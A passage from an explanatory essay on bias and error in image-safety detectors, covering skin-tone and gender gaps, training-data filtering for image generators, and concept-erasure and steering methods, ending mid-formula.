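Hashtags are open to the same trick as the words "breast cancer" on pornography, and an invented example shows what happens as the trick spreads. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 pornographic pictures for every photograph of Himba dress. People who post the Himba photographs add the hashtag "Himba" 80 percent of the time, and people who post pornography add it 0.1 percent of the time. Among pictures with the hashtag, the odds that a picture shows Himba dress are

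$$\frac{1 \times 0.8}{1000 \times 0.001} = 0.8$$

or about 44 percent. A platform could afford to have people check all of these. But if pornographers learn that the hashtag delays removal and 10 percent of them start to use it, the proportion falls to 0.8 percent. Reviewers would then have to look at more than a hundred pictures to find one that deserved the exemption.

Reading the text can also cause new false flags. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two vision-language models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, classified a harmless meme as hateful, apparently because it contained the word "Jewish". This is one example from older models, so it doesn't show how often the error happens. But a model that reacts to the name of a religion could flag a picture of a festival because its explanatory caption names the religion.

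Context is more useful when it is hard to fake. A long history of posting from northern Namibia is better evidence than a hashtag, though new accounts don't have one. The Oversight Board also suggested letting Indigenous communities report wrongful removals and misleading pictures directly to Meta through its existing programme for trusted outside groups.

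## Skin tone: false flags and missed harm

The main published audit found that all three of its detectors wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people. This contradicts the common belief that image detectors block darker-skinned people more often. The Himba posts that Meta removed fit that belief, but they are weak evidence about skin tone because Meta's classifier targeted bare breasts, and Meta's rule applies to white women too.

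A group can have fewer of its pictures wrongly flagged and still be treated worse. A detector that gives low scores to pictures of that group will block fewer of their holiday photographs, but it may also miss pictures of someone abusing them. Figures OpenAI published in November 2026 show a large gap of this kind for images tagged as showing Black children.

### Skin tone in the audit of three detectors

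For this part of their audit, Leu and colleagues kept only pictures in which everyone had the same perceived skin tone, either "lighter" or "darker". This left 8,607 pictures of lighter-skinned people and 1,048 of darker-skinned people from GCC, and 10,635 lighter and 1,358 darker from MSCOCO. The numbers in brackets are counts of flagged pictures, calculated from the published rates.

| Detector and collection | Lighter | Darker | Lighter rate divided by darker |
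|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's detector, GCC | 8.35% (719) | 1.91% (20) | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion checker, GCC | 5.19% (447) | 1.62% (17) | 3.2 |
| NSFW-CNN, GCC | 0.73% (63) | 0.10% (1) | 7.7 |
| LAION's detector, MSCOCO | 2.35% (250) | 1.18% (16) | 2.0 |
| Stable Diffusion checker, MSCOCO | 1.59% (169) | 0.74% (10) | 2.2 |
| NSFW-CNN, MSCOCO | 0.49% (52) | 0.22% (3) | 2.2 |

Leu and colleagues advise caution because there were about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people as of darker-skinned people. With so few pictures of darker-skinned people, chance has more influence on their rates, though the imbalance doesn't by itself push either group's rate up or down. For LAION's detector on GCC, the 95 percent confidence interval for the darker-skinned rate is about 1.2 to 2.9 percent, still far below 8.35 percent.

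The results for NSFW-CNN are much less certain. If it had flagged darker-skinned people in MSCOCO at the same rate as lighter-skinned people, it would have flagged about seven pictures of them instead of three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The audit's description of skin tone as a weaker signal than gender is true of LAION's detector but not of the Stable Diffusion checker. In GCC, the checker's skin-tone gap was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for gender. In MSCOCO, it had almost no gender gap but flagged lighter-skinned people about twice as often as darker-skinned people.

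### What might explain the gap

LAION's detector flagged far more women than men, so a larger share of women among the lighter-skinned pictures would raise their rate. The published gender rates give an idea of how large the imbalance would have to be. If skin tone had no effect of its own, a group in which a share $w$ of the pictures showed women would have a false positive rate of about

$$0.66\% + 17.87\% \times w$$

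Women would have to make up 43 percent of the pictures of lighter-skinned people to produce the 8.35 percent figure, but only 7 percent of the pictures of darker-skinned people to produce the 1.91 percent figure. A difference that large seems unlikely, although the audit doesn't include the data needed to rule it out.

Gender explains the Stable Diffusion checker's skin-tone gap even less well. In GCC, the checker flagged 5.5 percent of pictures of women and 4.1 percent of pictures of men, so no mix of women and men at those rates could produce the 1.6 percent rate for darker-skinned people. Age doesn't explain the gap either, because the lowest rate for any age group was 4.0 percent.

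Clothing and setting are harder to rule out. Web photographs of lighter-skinned people might include more beaches and fashion shoots, while those of darker-skinned people might include more news or sport. Nobody has compared these detectors' results on the two groups' pictures with exposed skin and pose held constant.

The detectors may also have learned light skin as a cue. If most of the pornography in a training collection showed light-skinned people, a network could give weight to lighter skin, as it does to women's faces. This is a guess, since the makers haven't published the skin tones in their training pictures.

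Two of the three detectors are built on CLIP, which has shown bias against Black people on other labels. In an early audit described in Biometric Update's *Bias found in new OpenAI computer vision model*, researchers gave CLIP 10,000 face photographs and added insulting categories, including "gorilla" and "criminal", to its list of choices. CLIP put 4.9 percent of the faces in a non-human category. The rate for Black people was about 14 percent, the highest of any racial group, according to the paper by Radford and colleagues that introduced the model. The same model can make this degrading mistake about Black people more often and still support NSFW detectors that flag darker-skinned people less often, so the direction of a bias has to be measured separately for each label.

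### OpenAI's detector for child abuse images

OpenAI (2026) published its new CSAM detector with a model card, a document describing how a model was built and how well it works. ROOST, which helped launch the detector, calls the card the first for any detector of this kind. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and evaluate the detector on material from past cases, which few organisations may legally hold.

The detector scores how likely an image is to show child sexual abuse, and separately flags abuse images that may be AI-generated. Its model card covers photographs and generated images, and reports results by estimated age, race and sex. The detector hasn't been tested on video.

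Rodriguez and colleagues report the card's recall by race. The main signal flagged about 61.3 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other groups. It therefore missed about 38.7 percent of the abusive images tagged as Black, roughly two and a half to four times the 9.7 to 15.5 percent it missed in the other groups.

OpenAI announced a 48 percent fall in flags. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) says the estimate came from uploads to ChatGPT and may not carry over to other services. The figure also doesn't show whether all groups benefit, because a detector could find the same total number of abusive images while finding more images of one group and fewer of another.

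Early partners' results also vary with the setting. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, according to Newsroom America, while fal's reviewers confirmed 72 percent of high-confidence flags. These figures measure different things, since a company may not ban everyone whose picture it flags, but the gap is still a reason not to apply one service's figures to another.

The racial gap may partly reflect the kinds of images in the test. ROOST says the detector is also weaker on images of the youngest children. If those images made up a larger share of the images tagged as Black, age could account for part of the gap. Differences in image quality or in the share of AI-generated images could also contribute. Results for each race within each age group would help separate these explanations.

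Other developers haven't published comparable cards, so OpenAI's detector may be better or worse than its rivals on this measure. Rodriguez and colleagues think it reasonable to expect similar gaps in other detectors. They also credit OpenAI for publishing a result that could draw criticism.

Publishing such figures can lead to improvements. IBM and Microsoft reduced their face-analysis errors on darker-skinned women after researchers published the error rates in 2018.

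### When a group's scores run lower

At a shared threshold, a group whose pictures all score lower gets fewer false flags and more misses. An old way of finding skin shows how one cause can produce both. Kovač, Peer and Solina (2003), in *Human Skin Colour Clustering for Face Detection*, gave a rule for daylight photographs that tests the red, green and blue values of each pixel, which run from 0 to 255:

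$$R > 95,\quad G > 40,\quad B > 20,\quad \max - \min > 15,\quad |R - G| > 15,\quad R > G,\quad R > B$$

Here "max" and "min" are the largest and smallest of the three values. A light-skinned cheek with values of 210, 160 and 135 passes every test. A dark-skinned cheek with values of 80, 50 and 38 has the right balance of colours but fails the first test because it isn't bright enough. A nudity filter using this rule would wrongly block fewer beach photographs of dark-skinned people but miss more pornography showing them. The same would happen with light-skinned people in deep shade.

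The 1996 filter by Fleck and colleagues used hue and saturation instead, which vary less with brightness. That helps, but camera noise can badly distort the hue of very dark pixels. Neural networks don't need a fixed colour rule, but they can learn a similar one if most of their explicit examples show light skin.

The recall gap in OpenAI's card doesn't prove that all pictures of Black children score lower. The invented example below starts from a detector with a 1 percent false positive rate and 87 percent recall, and assumes that scores follow bell curves of equal width.

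| Change for one group | False positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1% | 87% |
| Harmful and harmless pictures both score lower | 0.1% | 63% |
| Only harmful pictures score lower | 1% | 63% |
| Harmful pictures score lower, harmless ones score higher | 2.7% | 63% |

Recall is the same in the last three rows, but the rate at which the group's harmless pictures are wrongly flagged differs widely. In the last row, the detector is worse at telling this group's harmful and harmless pictures apart, so it misses more of the harmful ones and wrongly flags more of the harmless ones. The published recall figures are consistent with any of these three rows.

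Any link between this gap and the audit by Leu and colleagues is conjecture, although lower scores for darker skin would explain both findings. The audit tested adult-content detectors on harmless pictures, while OpenAI's recall figures come from a different detector and task and are broken down by race instead of skin tone.

Researchers could test the conjecture that darker skin lowers scores across the board. Under the same bell-curve assumption, the gap for LAION's detector on GCC corresponds to a difference in average score of about 0.7 standard deviations. If scores for explicit pictures differ by the same amount, a threshold that catches 90 percent of those showing lighter-skinned adults would catch only about 72 percent of those showing darker-skinned adults. Equal recall for the two groups would be strong evidence against the conjecture.

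### Removals that Black users report

Some evidence suggests that platforms remove too much of what Black people post. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) surveyed social media users for *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*. Conservative, transgender and Black participants reported losing posts or accounts more often than other participants did.

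Conservative participants' removed posts included misinformation and hate speech, and often broke the sites' rules. Black participants often lost posts about racism or racial justice that followed the rules or fell into a grey area. Transgender participants often had posts removed as adult content even though the posts followed the site's guidelines.

This is good evidence that Black users experience wrongful removals, but weak evidence that image detectors cause them. The survey relied on self-reports, and people who post more have more posts that can be removed. A post about racism may also contain words that set off a text detector, whatever the writer's skin tone.

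Detectors that process only text, not images, have a well-documented problem of this kind. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that models trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes a related fix, also for text. OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled in the subject with either a demographic group, which makes the sentence hateful, or an object such as "black blanket", which doesn't. Adding 69,000 such examples reduced the bias somewhat and raised an earlier model's average precision on hateful text from 0.417 to 0.551.

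Users' reports can also produce unequal removals. Suppose people report 2 in every 1,000 harmless posts by one group and 1 in every 1,000 by another, and reviewers wrongly remove a tenth of the reported posts. The first group loses harmless posts at twice the rate, even though the reviewers are equally accurate for both groups and no detector is involved. A platform would have to record how it found each post to tell this apart from a biased detector.

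In the best-known case about a photograph, The Observer reported in August 2020 that Instagram had repeatedly removed a picture of Nyome Nicholas-Williams, a Black British plus-size model, with her eyes closed and her arms wrapped around her bare breasts. She pointed out that Instagram was full of pictures of thin white women wearing very little. Her supporters campaigned for the picture, and in October Instagram changed its rule.

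Instagram's old rule banned pictures of people squeezing their breasts because the company associated squeezing with pornography. The new rule allowed pictures of people hugging, cupping or holding their breasts, and told reviewers to leave a picture up if they were in doubt. The old rule probably affected women with large breasts more, because large breasts change shape more when women fold their arms across them. A detector could have enforced that rule with equal accuracy for every skin tone and still removed more pictures of larger women.

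That doesn't rule out racial bias. Reviewers may have treated a Black woman's pose as sexual when they would have excused the same pose in a white woman, and her race and body size could have combined to influence their decision. One woman's photographs aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but comparing similar pictures of larger and smaller women, both Black and white, could help.

### How annotators label skin tone

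All the skin-tone rates above depend on someone classifying people's skin as lighter or darker. Many annotators use the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it in 1975 to predict how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The first version covered only white people, and the two darkest types were added later.

The MSCOCO labels in the audit come from *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* by Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021). Online workers chose a Fitzpatrick type for each person, and the researchers combined the three lighter types into one group and the three darker types into another. A person with light brown skin and one with very dark skin can therefore both count as "darker". If scores fall steadily as skin gets darker, this grouping hides the full difference between people with the lightest and darkest skin.

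Labelling mistakes matter more because the groups differ so much in size. If workers wrongly marked 2 percent of GCC's lighter-skinned pictures as darker, those pictures would make up about a sixth of the darker group. Lighter-skinned pictures have a higher false positive rate, so they would raise the darker group's average, and the true gap would be wider than the published one. Mistakes that depend on lighting could instead make the published gap too wide. A bright flash makes skin look lighter, and if detectors also react to flash photography, some of the apparent effect of skin tone would come from the lighting.

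Software can measure skin colour directly, but it has the same trouble with light. A common measure is the individual typology angle, calculated from a pixel's lightness $L^*$ and its position $b^*$ on a scale from blue to yellow:

$$\text{angle} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

A cheek with a lightness of 65 and a $b^*$ of 18 has an angle of about 40 degrees, which counts as "intermediate". If a shadow lowers the lightness to 55 and leaves $b^*$ unchanged, the angle falls to 16 degrees and the same cheek counts as "tan".

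Rodriguez and colleagues point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance. A child tagged as Black may have lighter skin than a South Asian child listed under another group in the card. So we can't tell from the 61.3 percent figure whether the detector performs poorly on dark skin or on some other feature more common in the images tagged as Black.

### What a balanced test would need

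A better test would run one detector on harmful and harmless pictures of every group and publish the scores as well as the flags. Researchers could then see whether a group's scores are lower overall or whether the detector is worse at separating that group's harmful pictures from its harmless ones. They could also check whether a different threshold would narrow the gap.

The pictures should match as closely as possible in gender, age, clothing, pose, exposed skin and lighting. Researchers can get close by editing only the skin tone of a photograph and scoring both versions. Editing can leave traces that affect the score, so they should also edit some pictures without changing the skin tone and check that the scores stay the same. To label skin tone, they could ask several annotators to rate each person on the Monk scale, a set of ten shades that Google released with the sociologist Ellis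 Monk in 2022.

The test also needs enough pictures of each group. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 1 and 2 percent, researchers would need about 2,300 harmless pictures per group, more than twice as many darker-skinned pictures as GCC supplied. Testing women and men separately would double the number needed. Recall gaps can be easier to detect because they are often larger. Researchers would need about 55 harmful images per group to detect a difference between recall rates of 61.3 and 84.5 percent, and about 700 for a difference between 85 and 90 percent.

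For adult nudity, researchers could build such a collection from pictures whose subjects have consented. Nobody can do that for child abuse images, so outside testers need help from organisations that may legally hold them. OpenAI's card calls for shared, independent tests, and ROOST has started research, led by Rebecca Portnoff, into the accuracy of CSAM detectors. Running several companies' detectors on the same images would show whether the gap for Black children is specific to OpenAI's detector or common in the field.

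## Filtering the pictures a generator learns from

Makers of image generators also use harm detectors to filter their training data, so a detector's false flags remove harmless pictures from it. If the wrongly flagged pictures mostly show one group of people, that group becomes rarer in the training data than it was on the web, and the generator will tend to draw it less often or less well.

### How false flags change the mix

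Suppose a builder has 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, all harmless, and filters them with LAION's detector. At the rates Leu and colleagues measured on the GCC photographs, the filter removes 18.5 percent of the women's pictures and 0.7 percent of the men's. That leaves 815 pictures of women and 993 of men, so the women's share falls from 50 to 45.1 percent.

If the collection starts with $r$ pictures of men for each picture of a woman, and the filter wrongly removes shares $f_m$ and $f_w$, the new ratio is

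$$r' = r \times \frac{1 - f_m}{1 - f_w} = r \times \frac{0.9934}{0.8147} \approx 1.22\,r$$

The filter increases the existing imbalance. Pictures of women made up 36 percent of the single-gender GCC pictures in the audit, and filtering would reduce that share to 32 percent.

All this assumes that the generator's data resemble the audited photographs and that the builder uses the audit's threshold of 0.7. With the rates for MSCOCO, a collection with equal numbers of women and men would be 48.9 percent female after filtering. With NSFW-CNN instead of LAION's detector, it would be 49.7 percent female even at the GCC rates. LAION's detector flagged lighter-skinned people more often, so filtering with it would raise the darker-skinned share of the GCC pictures slightly, from 10.9 to 11.5 percent.

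Totals for women and men can also obscure much larger losses of particular kinds of pictures. If a million pictures of women include 1,000 of breastfeeding and a filter removes 900 of those, the number of women's pictures falls by less than 0.1 percent, but the generator loses 90 percent of its examples of breastfeeding.

### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

In late 2022 Stability AI released version 2.0 of its open generator, Stable Diffusion. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card*, the developers trained it on part of LAION-5B, filtered with LAION's detector at "punsafe=0.1". "Punsafe" is the detector's score, so they kept only pictures scoring below about 0.1.

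A few weeks after Stable Diffusion 2.0, Stability AI released version 2.1 with a looser filter. *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates* (2022) says the first filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset". Version 2.0 was better at buildings, wildlife and landscapes, but users had to work harder to get good pictures of people. The company said the new setting still removed adult content, with fewer false positives.

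Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card* gives the new setting as 0.98. This higher threshold makes the filter much looser, since it now removes only pictures that the detector rates as almost certainly harmful. LAION recommended 0.5, according to *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023).

| Score from LAION's detector | Version 2.0 (0.1) | LAION's advice (0.5) | Version 2.1 (0.98) |
|---|---|---|---|
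| 0.05 | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 0.30 | Removed | Kept | Kept |
| 0.90 | Removed | Removed | Kept |
| 0.99 | Removed | Removed | Removed |

By the cost formula for thresholds, Stability AI went within a few weeks from treating a miss as nine times as bad as a false flag to treating a false flag as 49 times as bad as a miss. The company probably didn't think of it in those terms.

Stability AI didn't say how many pictures of people the first filter had removed. If the loss was as dramatic as it said, much of it must have come from pictures that scored between 0.1 and 0.45, which the detector had rated more likely safe than not. When LAION (2024) cleaned up LAION-5B, a cutoff of 0.45 removed about 3 percent of the collection. In a similar web collection, software found faces in about 18 percent of pictures. Even if all the pictures above 0.45 showed faces, they would make up only about a sixth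 of the pictures with faces.

The filter wasn't the only difference between the versions, so it can't fully explain the problems with version 2.0 or the improvements in version 2.1. Version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the part that processes the user's request. Version 2.1 had more training, which continued from the earlier training instead of starting from scratch. Stability AI trained the smaller 2.1 model for 1.4 million steps on the strictly filtered data, then for another 220,000 steps on the loosely filtered data.

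### OpenAI's reweighting for DALL-E 2

OpenAI had already measured a similar problem. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, from 2022, describes how it removed sexual and violent images from the training data of its generator DALL-E 2. To test the filters, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered copy produced less explicit material, as intended, but when asked for "a ceo", it drew almost only men. The unfiltered copy also drew more men than women, but by a smaller margin.

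The filters examined only the images, but OpenAI could count the words in each image's caption before and after filtering. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent, and "man" became 6 percent less frequent. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have fallen from 50 to 47.8 percent of their combined uses. That shift is too small on its own to explain why a generator would draw almost all chief executives as men. The filters may have removed a much larger share of the women from business pictures than from the data as a whole, or the generator may have exaggerated the imbalance.

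OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may show women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may be biased against pictures of women. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later repeated both possibilities. A more accurate classifier would fix only the classifier bias.

OpenAI's remedy was to make the surviving pictures count for more or less in training. It trained a separate classifier to guess whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and gave each surviving picture the weight

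$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of being from the unfiltered collection, its weight is 0.8/0.2, or 4, and training treats it roughly as if it appeared four times. In the example of 815 women and 993 men, a classifier that used only gender would give each picture of a woman a weight of 1.11 and each picture of a man 0.91, which restores the balance.

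This correction works only if the classifier isn't too accurate. When a filter removes 5 percent of a collection, each remaining picture's share of the collection grows by the same factor, 1/0.95, whatever the picture shows. A classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would therefore give every remaining picture the same weight and correct nothing. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier so that it would pick up broad categories rather than the exact rule.

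After reweighting, the change for each word was only about 1 percent, down for one and up for the other. That is a good result for a fix that takes little effort, though word counts only indirectly measure what a generator will draw.

Reweighting can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter removed completely, and it works poorly when only a few are left. If 100 breastfeeding pictures remain out of 1,000, a weight of 10 restores the total but not the variety, because the generator trains on the same 100 pictures repeatedly. OpenAI reported in the same document that near-duplicates in the training data had led its model to copy training pictures, so very large weights might also lead to copying.

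### Why builders accept false positives

DALL-E 2's filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and OpenAI says most of those images broke no rule. OpenAI set the thresholds low on purpose, arguing that a developer can always train a model on more pictures later, but that removing something a model has already learned is much harder. Stability AI's experience is consistent with the point about adding pictures later, since the company used further training to add people back when it raised its threshold from 0.1 to 0.98.

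The builders of LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection than LAION-5B, also chose to reduce misses "at the cost of more false positives" (Schuhmann, 2021), but for a different reason. They considered the wrongly deleted pictures acceptable because the web offered a vast supply of others. *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* explains that they used CLIP to compare each image with categories such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". They tagged an image "NSFW" if its two closest categories were both sexual, and "UNSURE" if only one was. They then deleted tagged images that seemed to involve children or had captions about animals, and left the other tagged images in the collection for users to filter.

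A builder with a vast supply of pictures can replace as many as the filter removes, but this doesn't restore the original mix of women and men. In the example of 815 women and 993 men, doubling the crawl doubles both counts and leaves the share of women at 45 percent.

The builders also checked 3,456 samples by hand:

| | Tagged NSFW | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Really NSFW | 4 | 8 |
| Safe | 73 | 3,371 |

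Only about 5 percent of the tags were right, and the tags missed 8 of the 12 explicit samples. Twelve samples are too few to estimate recall reliably, but the result suggests that a filter can produce many false positives and still miss much of the explicit material.

*Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports another sign that explicit images were missed. Among LAION-400M entries with "Latina" in the caption, 10,658 also had a word such as "porn", "sex" or "hot" in the caption or web address. Only 918 of these had the NSFW tag, and 4,013 were tagged as unlikely to be explicit. But the crude word search may have matched parts of words, such as the "hot" in "photo", so some of those entries were probably harmless.

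Some dataset builders still accept false positives in order to miss fewer NSFW images. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, May 2026) describes an open collection of 103.8 million captioned images and a generator with 4 billion parameters trained on it. The team ran three NSFW detectors, including one from the dating app Bumble, and removed every image that any of them flagged. This removed 1.19 million images, about 1 percent of the pool.

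Aubin and colleagues found that many of the images just above the cutoff for Bumble's detector were only mildly unsafe or entirely safe, and that the nudity was typically in sculptures and paintings. Many images rejected by another detector, Falcon, also weren't clearly unsafe. These findings describe examples, so they don't give a false positive rate.

The art tests by Riccio and colleagues show how many artworks the "any of three" rule can remove. At least one of their three detectors flagged 88 of the 143 censored works (62 percent) and 1,252 of the 3,173 WikiArt nudes (39 percent), so a builder who filtered with those detectors under this rule would lose all of these works. Aubin and colleagues used a different set of detectors, so their losses may be smaller.

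About 13 percent of the MONET images were made by other generators. If those generators were trained on filtered data, MONET may inherit gaps from filters that its builders never ran.

### A filter for captions with a similar effect

Builders also filter for quality, which can change who appears in the data even when they aren't trying to remove harmful images. A common method uses CLIP to measure how well each image matches its caption and discards the poor matches. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) studied this filter in *Who's in and who's out?*, using 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, the raw web collection for DataComp, a benchmark for dataset building. The filter keeps the best-matching 30 percent of pairs.

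The researchers ran 100,000 of the images through Amazon's Rekognition and studied about 11,000 in which it found exactly one face. Images that the software labelled male passed the filter 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labelled female. Male images outnumbered female ones by 42.1 percent before filtering and by 63.9 percent afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent.

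Among people who looked younger than 20, the filter kept female faces more often than male faces, but it kept older women less often than older men. It rejected captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much more often than captions naming other groups. It kept 48 percent of pairs with English captions, compared with 30 percent of all pairs, and it kept pairs from Western websites more often than pairs from other websites.

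Hong and colleagues grouped faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. The filter dropped images in the Asian group most often, followed by the White, Latino and Black groups. Within the Black group, it kept 35 percent of the men's images and 29 percent of the women's.

Software assigned all these labels, and it makes mistakes. The researchers also warn that some groups' pictures may come from websites with better captions, so the filter may be responding to the captions rather than the people, though the generator's training data is lopsided either way.

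The effects of harm filters and caption filters can compound. In the first example, LAION's detector left 1.22 pictures of men for each picture of a woman. The caption filter raised the male-to-female ratio by a factor of about 1.15. If a collection began with equal numbers, the two filters together would give a ratio of 1.41, leaving it about 42 percent female. This assumes that the filters act independently and that both sets of rates apply to the same data.

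### The case for strict filtering

The best reason to filter strictly is to keep images of child sexual abuse out of training data. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 1,008 links in LAION-5B to suspected abuse images. LAION withdrew the collection and, in August 2024, released a revised version after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations and Stanford. The original filters had missed all of those links, though LAION says many were probably dead.

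Matching against lists removes almost no harmless pictures, but builders still need a detector for new abuse images. LAION found that the overwhelming majority of the matches scored above 0.99 on its detector, so even the loose cutoff of 0.98 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 would have caught most of them. That cutoff would have missed the 92 samples that LAION reports scored below 0.95, though a lower one might have removed many of them. Builders can reasonably accept a lot of false flags to remove a few more pictures of this kind.

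Removing abuse images isn't enough either, because a generator can combine concepts it learned separately. Child safety groups therefore recommend removing all pictures of children from collections that also contain adult sexual content. This deliberately over-filters, since nearly all of those pictures are harmless. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the approach using a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery. The best of more than 20 detection methods found 94 percent of the pictures of children, which would still leave millions of them in a collection of billions. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when a company keeps its model private and none when anyone can download and retrain it.

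The filtered models also got worse at harmless requests. They had more trouble drawing playgrounds and were less likely to show young women when asked for "woman" or "mother". A builder could remove adult sexual content instead, as Runway says it does. That would avoid the problem with playgrounds, but Creţu and colleagues point out that sexual content is harder to define than childhood, so the filter would again have trouble with pictures of swimsuits and nursing mothers.

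Strict filtering also reduces other harmful output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures. They then gave each version 10,000 requests, 9,000 of them meant to provoke unsafe images.

| Training data | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|
| 9.6% unsafe | 26.4% |
| 5% unsafe | 25.5% |
| 1.2% unsafe, the original mix | 20.6% |
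| Everything flagged by one detector removed | 16.6% |
| Everything flagged by any of four detectors removed | 13.6% |

This is better evidence than comparing commercial generators, which differ in many ways besides their data. On the 1,000 ordinary requests, about 1 percent of outputs were unsafe regardless of the training data, so filtering mattered only when someone tried to get harmful pictures.

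The table also suggests that stricter filtering has diminishing returns. Removing the 1.2 percent of pictures that one detector flagged cut unsafe outputs by about 4 points. Removing every picture that any of the four detectors flagged cut them by another 3 points, but that meant discarding 14.7 percent of the pictures, about twelve times as many. Many of the additional pictures were probably harmless, since most had passed the first detector.

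Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of quality from removing the pictures that one detector flagged. They compared the generated images with real photographs, checked how well the images matched their captions, and predicted which ones people would prefer. A generator could do well on all three measures even if filtering had removed most pictures of breastfeeding or nude sculpture from its training data, because such pictures are a tiny part of any general test. To find those gaps, researchers would have to give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same prompts for nursing mothers, swimmers and marble statues, and compare the results.

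## Training a generator to avoid what a detector flags

Friedrich and colleagues found that a generator can still produce harmful pictures after its developers have filtered the training data. Retraining from scratch is expensive, so developers often change the finished model or how it runs. They can use a detector to pick examples that show the model what to avoid, to supply a score to optimise, or to count the unsafe pictures that remain.

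Most of these methods work on diffusion models, which start from random noise. At each step, a network uses the user's words to predict which part of the current picture is noise, and the program removes some of that noise, so changing the predictions changes the picture.

### Removing a concept by fine-tuning

ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, is one of five removal methods that Amara, Humayun and colleagues compared in *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025). It trains a copy of the generator to do the opposite of what the original does when it reads an unwanted word. Let $x$ be a half-finished picture and $c$ the unwanted concept, such as "nudity". The original model predicts noise $\epsilon_0(x)$ without any text and $\epsilon_0(x,c)$ when it reads the concept. The difference between the two is the direction in which the concept pushes the picture. ESD adjusts the copy's prediction,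 $\epsilon_\theta(x,c)$, to make this as small as possible:

$$\bigl\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x,c) - \bigl(\epsilon_0(x) - \eta\,[\epsilon_0(x,c) - \epsilon_0(x)]\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

The number $\eta$ sets the strength. If the original predicts 0.2 for one pixel without text and 0.5 with the word "nudity", then with $\eta = 1$ the copy learns to predict −0.1, which is as far below 0.2 as 0.5 is above it.

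This formula uses words chosen by the developer instead of a detector, and those words can be as broad as any label. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) removes nudity with a list that includes "bare" and "exposed", which also appear in harmless requests for bare feet or an exposed shoulder. *UnHype* (2026), which presents another removal method, acknowledges that suppression can partly follow keywords rather than the meaning of the request.

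Other methods learn from pictures. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SalUn, which uses unsafe images to find the weights that matter most for a concept, then trains the model to associate the concept with safe images. If a detector selects the unsafe images, the model also unlearns what the detector wrongly flagged.

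### Steering while the picture forms

Steering leaves the model's weights alone. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, present a method called UVR, which they tested on the FLUX.1 generators. They first generate two nude pictures, and software marks the unclothed body parts. UVR stores the model's internal numbers for the marked patches as "anchors". While a new picture is forming, it treats patch $i$ as unsafe if

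$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A} \frac{o_i \cdot a}{\sqrt{D}} \geq \tau$$

Here $o_i$ is the list of $D$ numbers that represents the patch, $A$ is the set of anchors and $\tau$ is a threshold. In effect, UVR puts a small detector inside the generator, and a lower $\tau$ makes it stricter. For an unsafe patch, UVR weakens the influence of the user's words and, in the first few steps, mixes in random noise:

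$$o_i' = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{o}_i + \alpha\,\epsilon$$

where $\tilde{o}_i$ is the patch after the weakening, $\epsilon$ is the noise and $\alpha$ is its share.

The anchors record how the model represents bare skin, so UVR would probably also disrupt pictures of a nursing mother's breast, although Yang and colleagues didn't test this. They say that medical, educational, artistic and journalistic pictures need context-aware moderation or human oversight as well.

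### Training on pairs of pictures

In preference training, the model sees two pictures for the same request, one labelled safe ($x^+$) and one unsafe ($x^-$). A common objective, direct preference optimisation, reduces

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+ \mid c)}{p_0(x^+ \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^- \mid c)}{p_0(x^- \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

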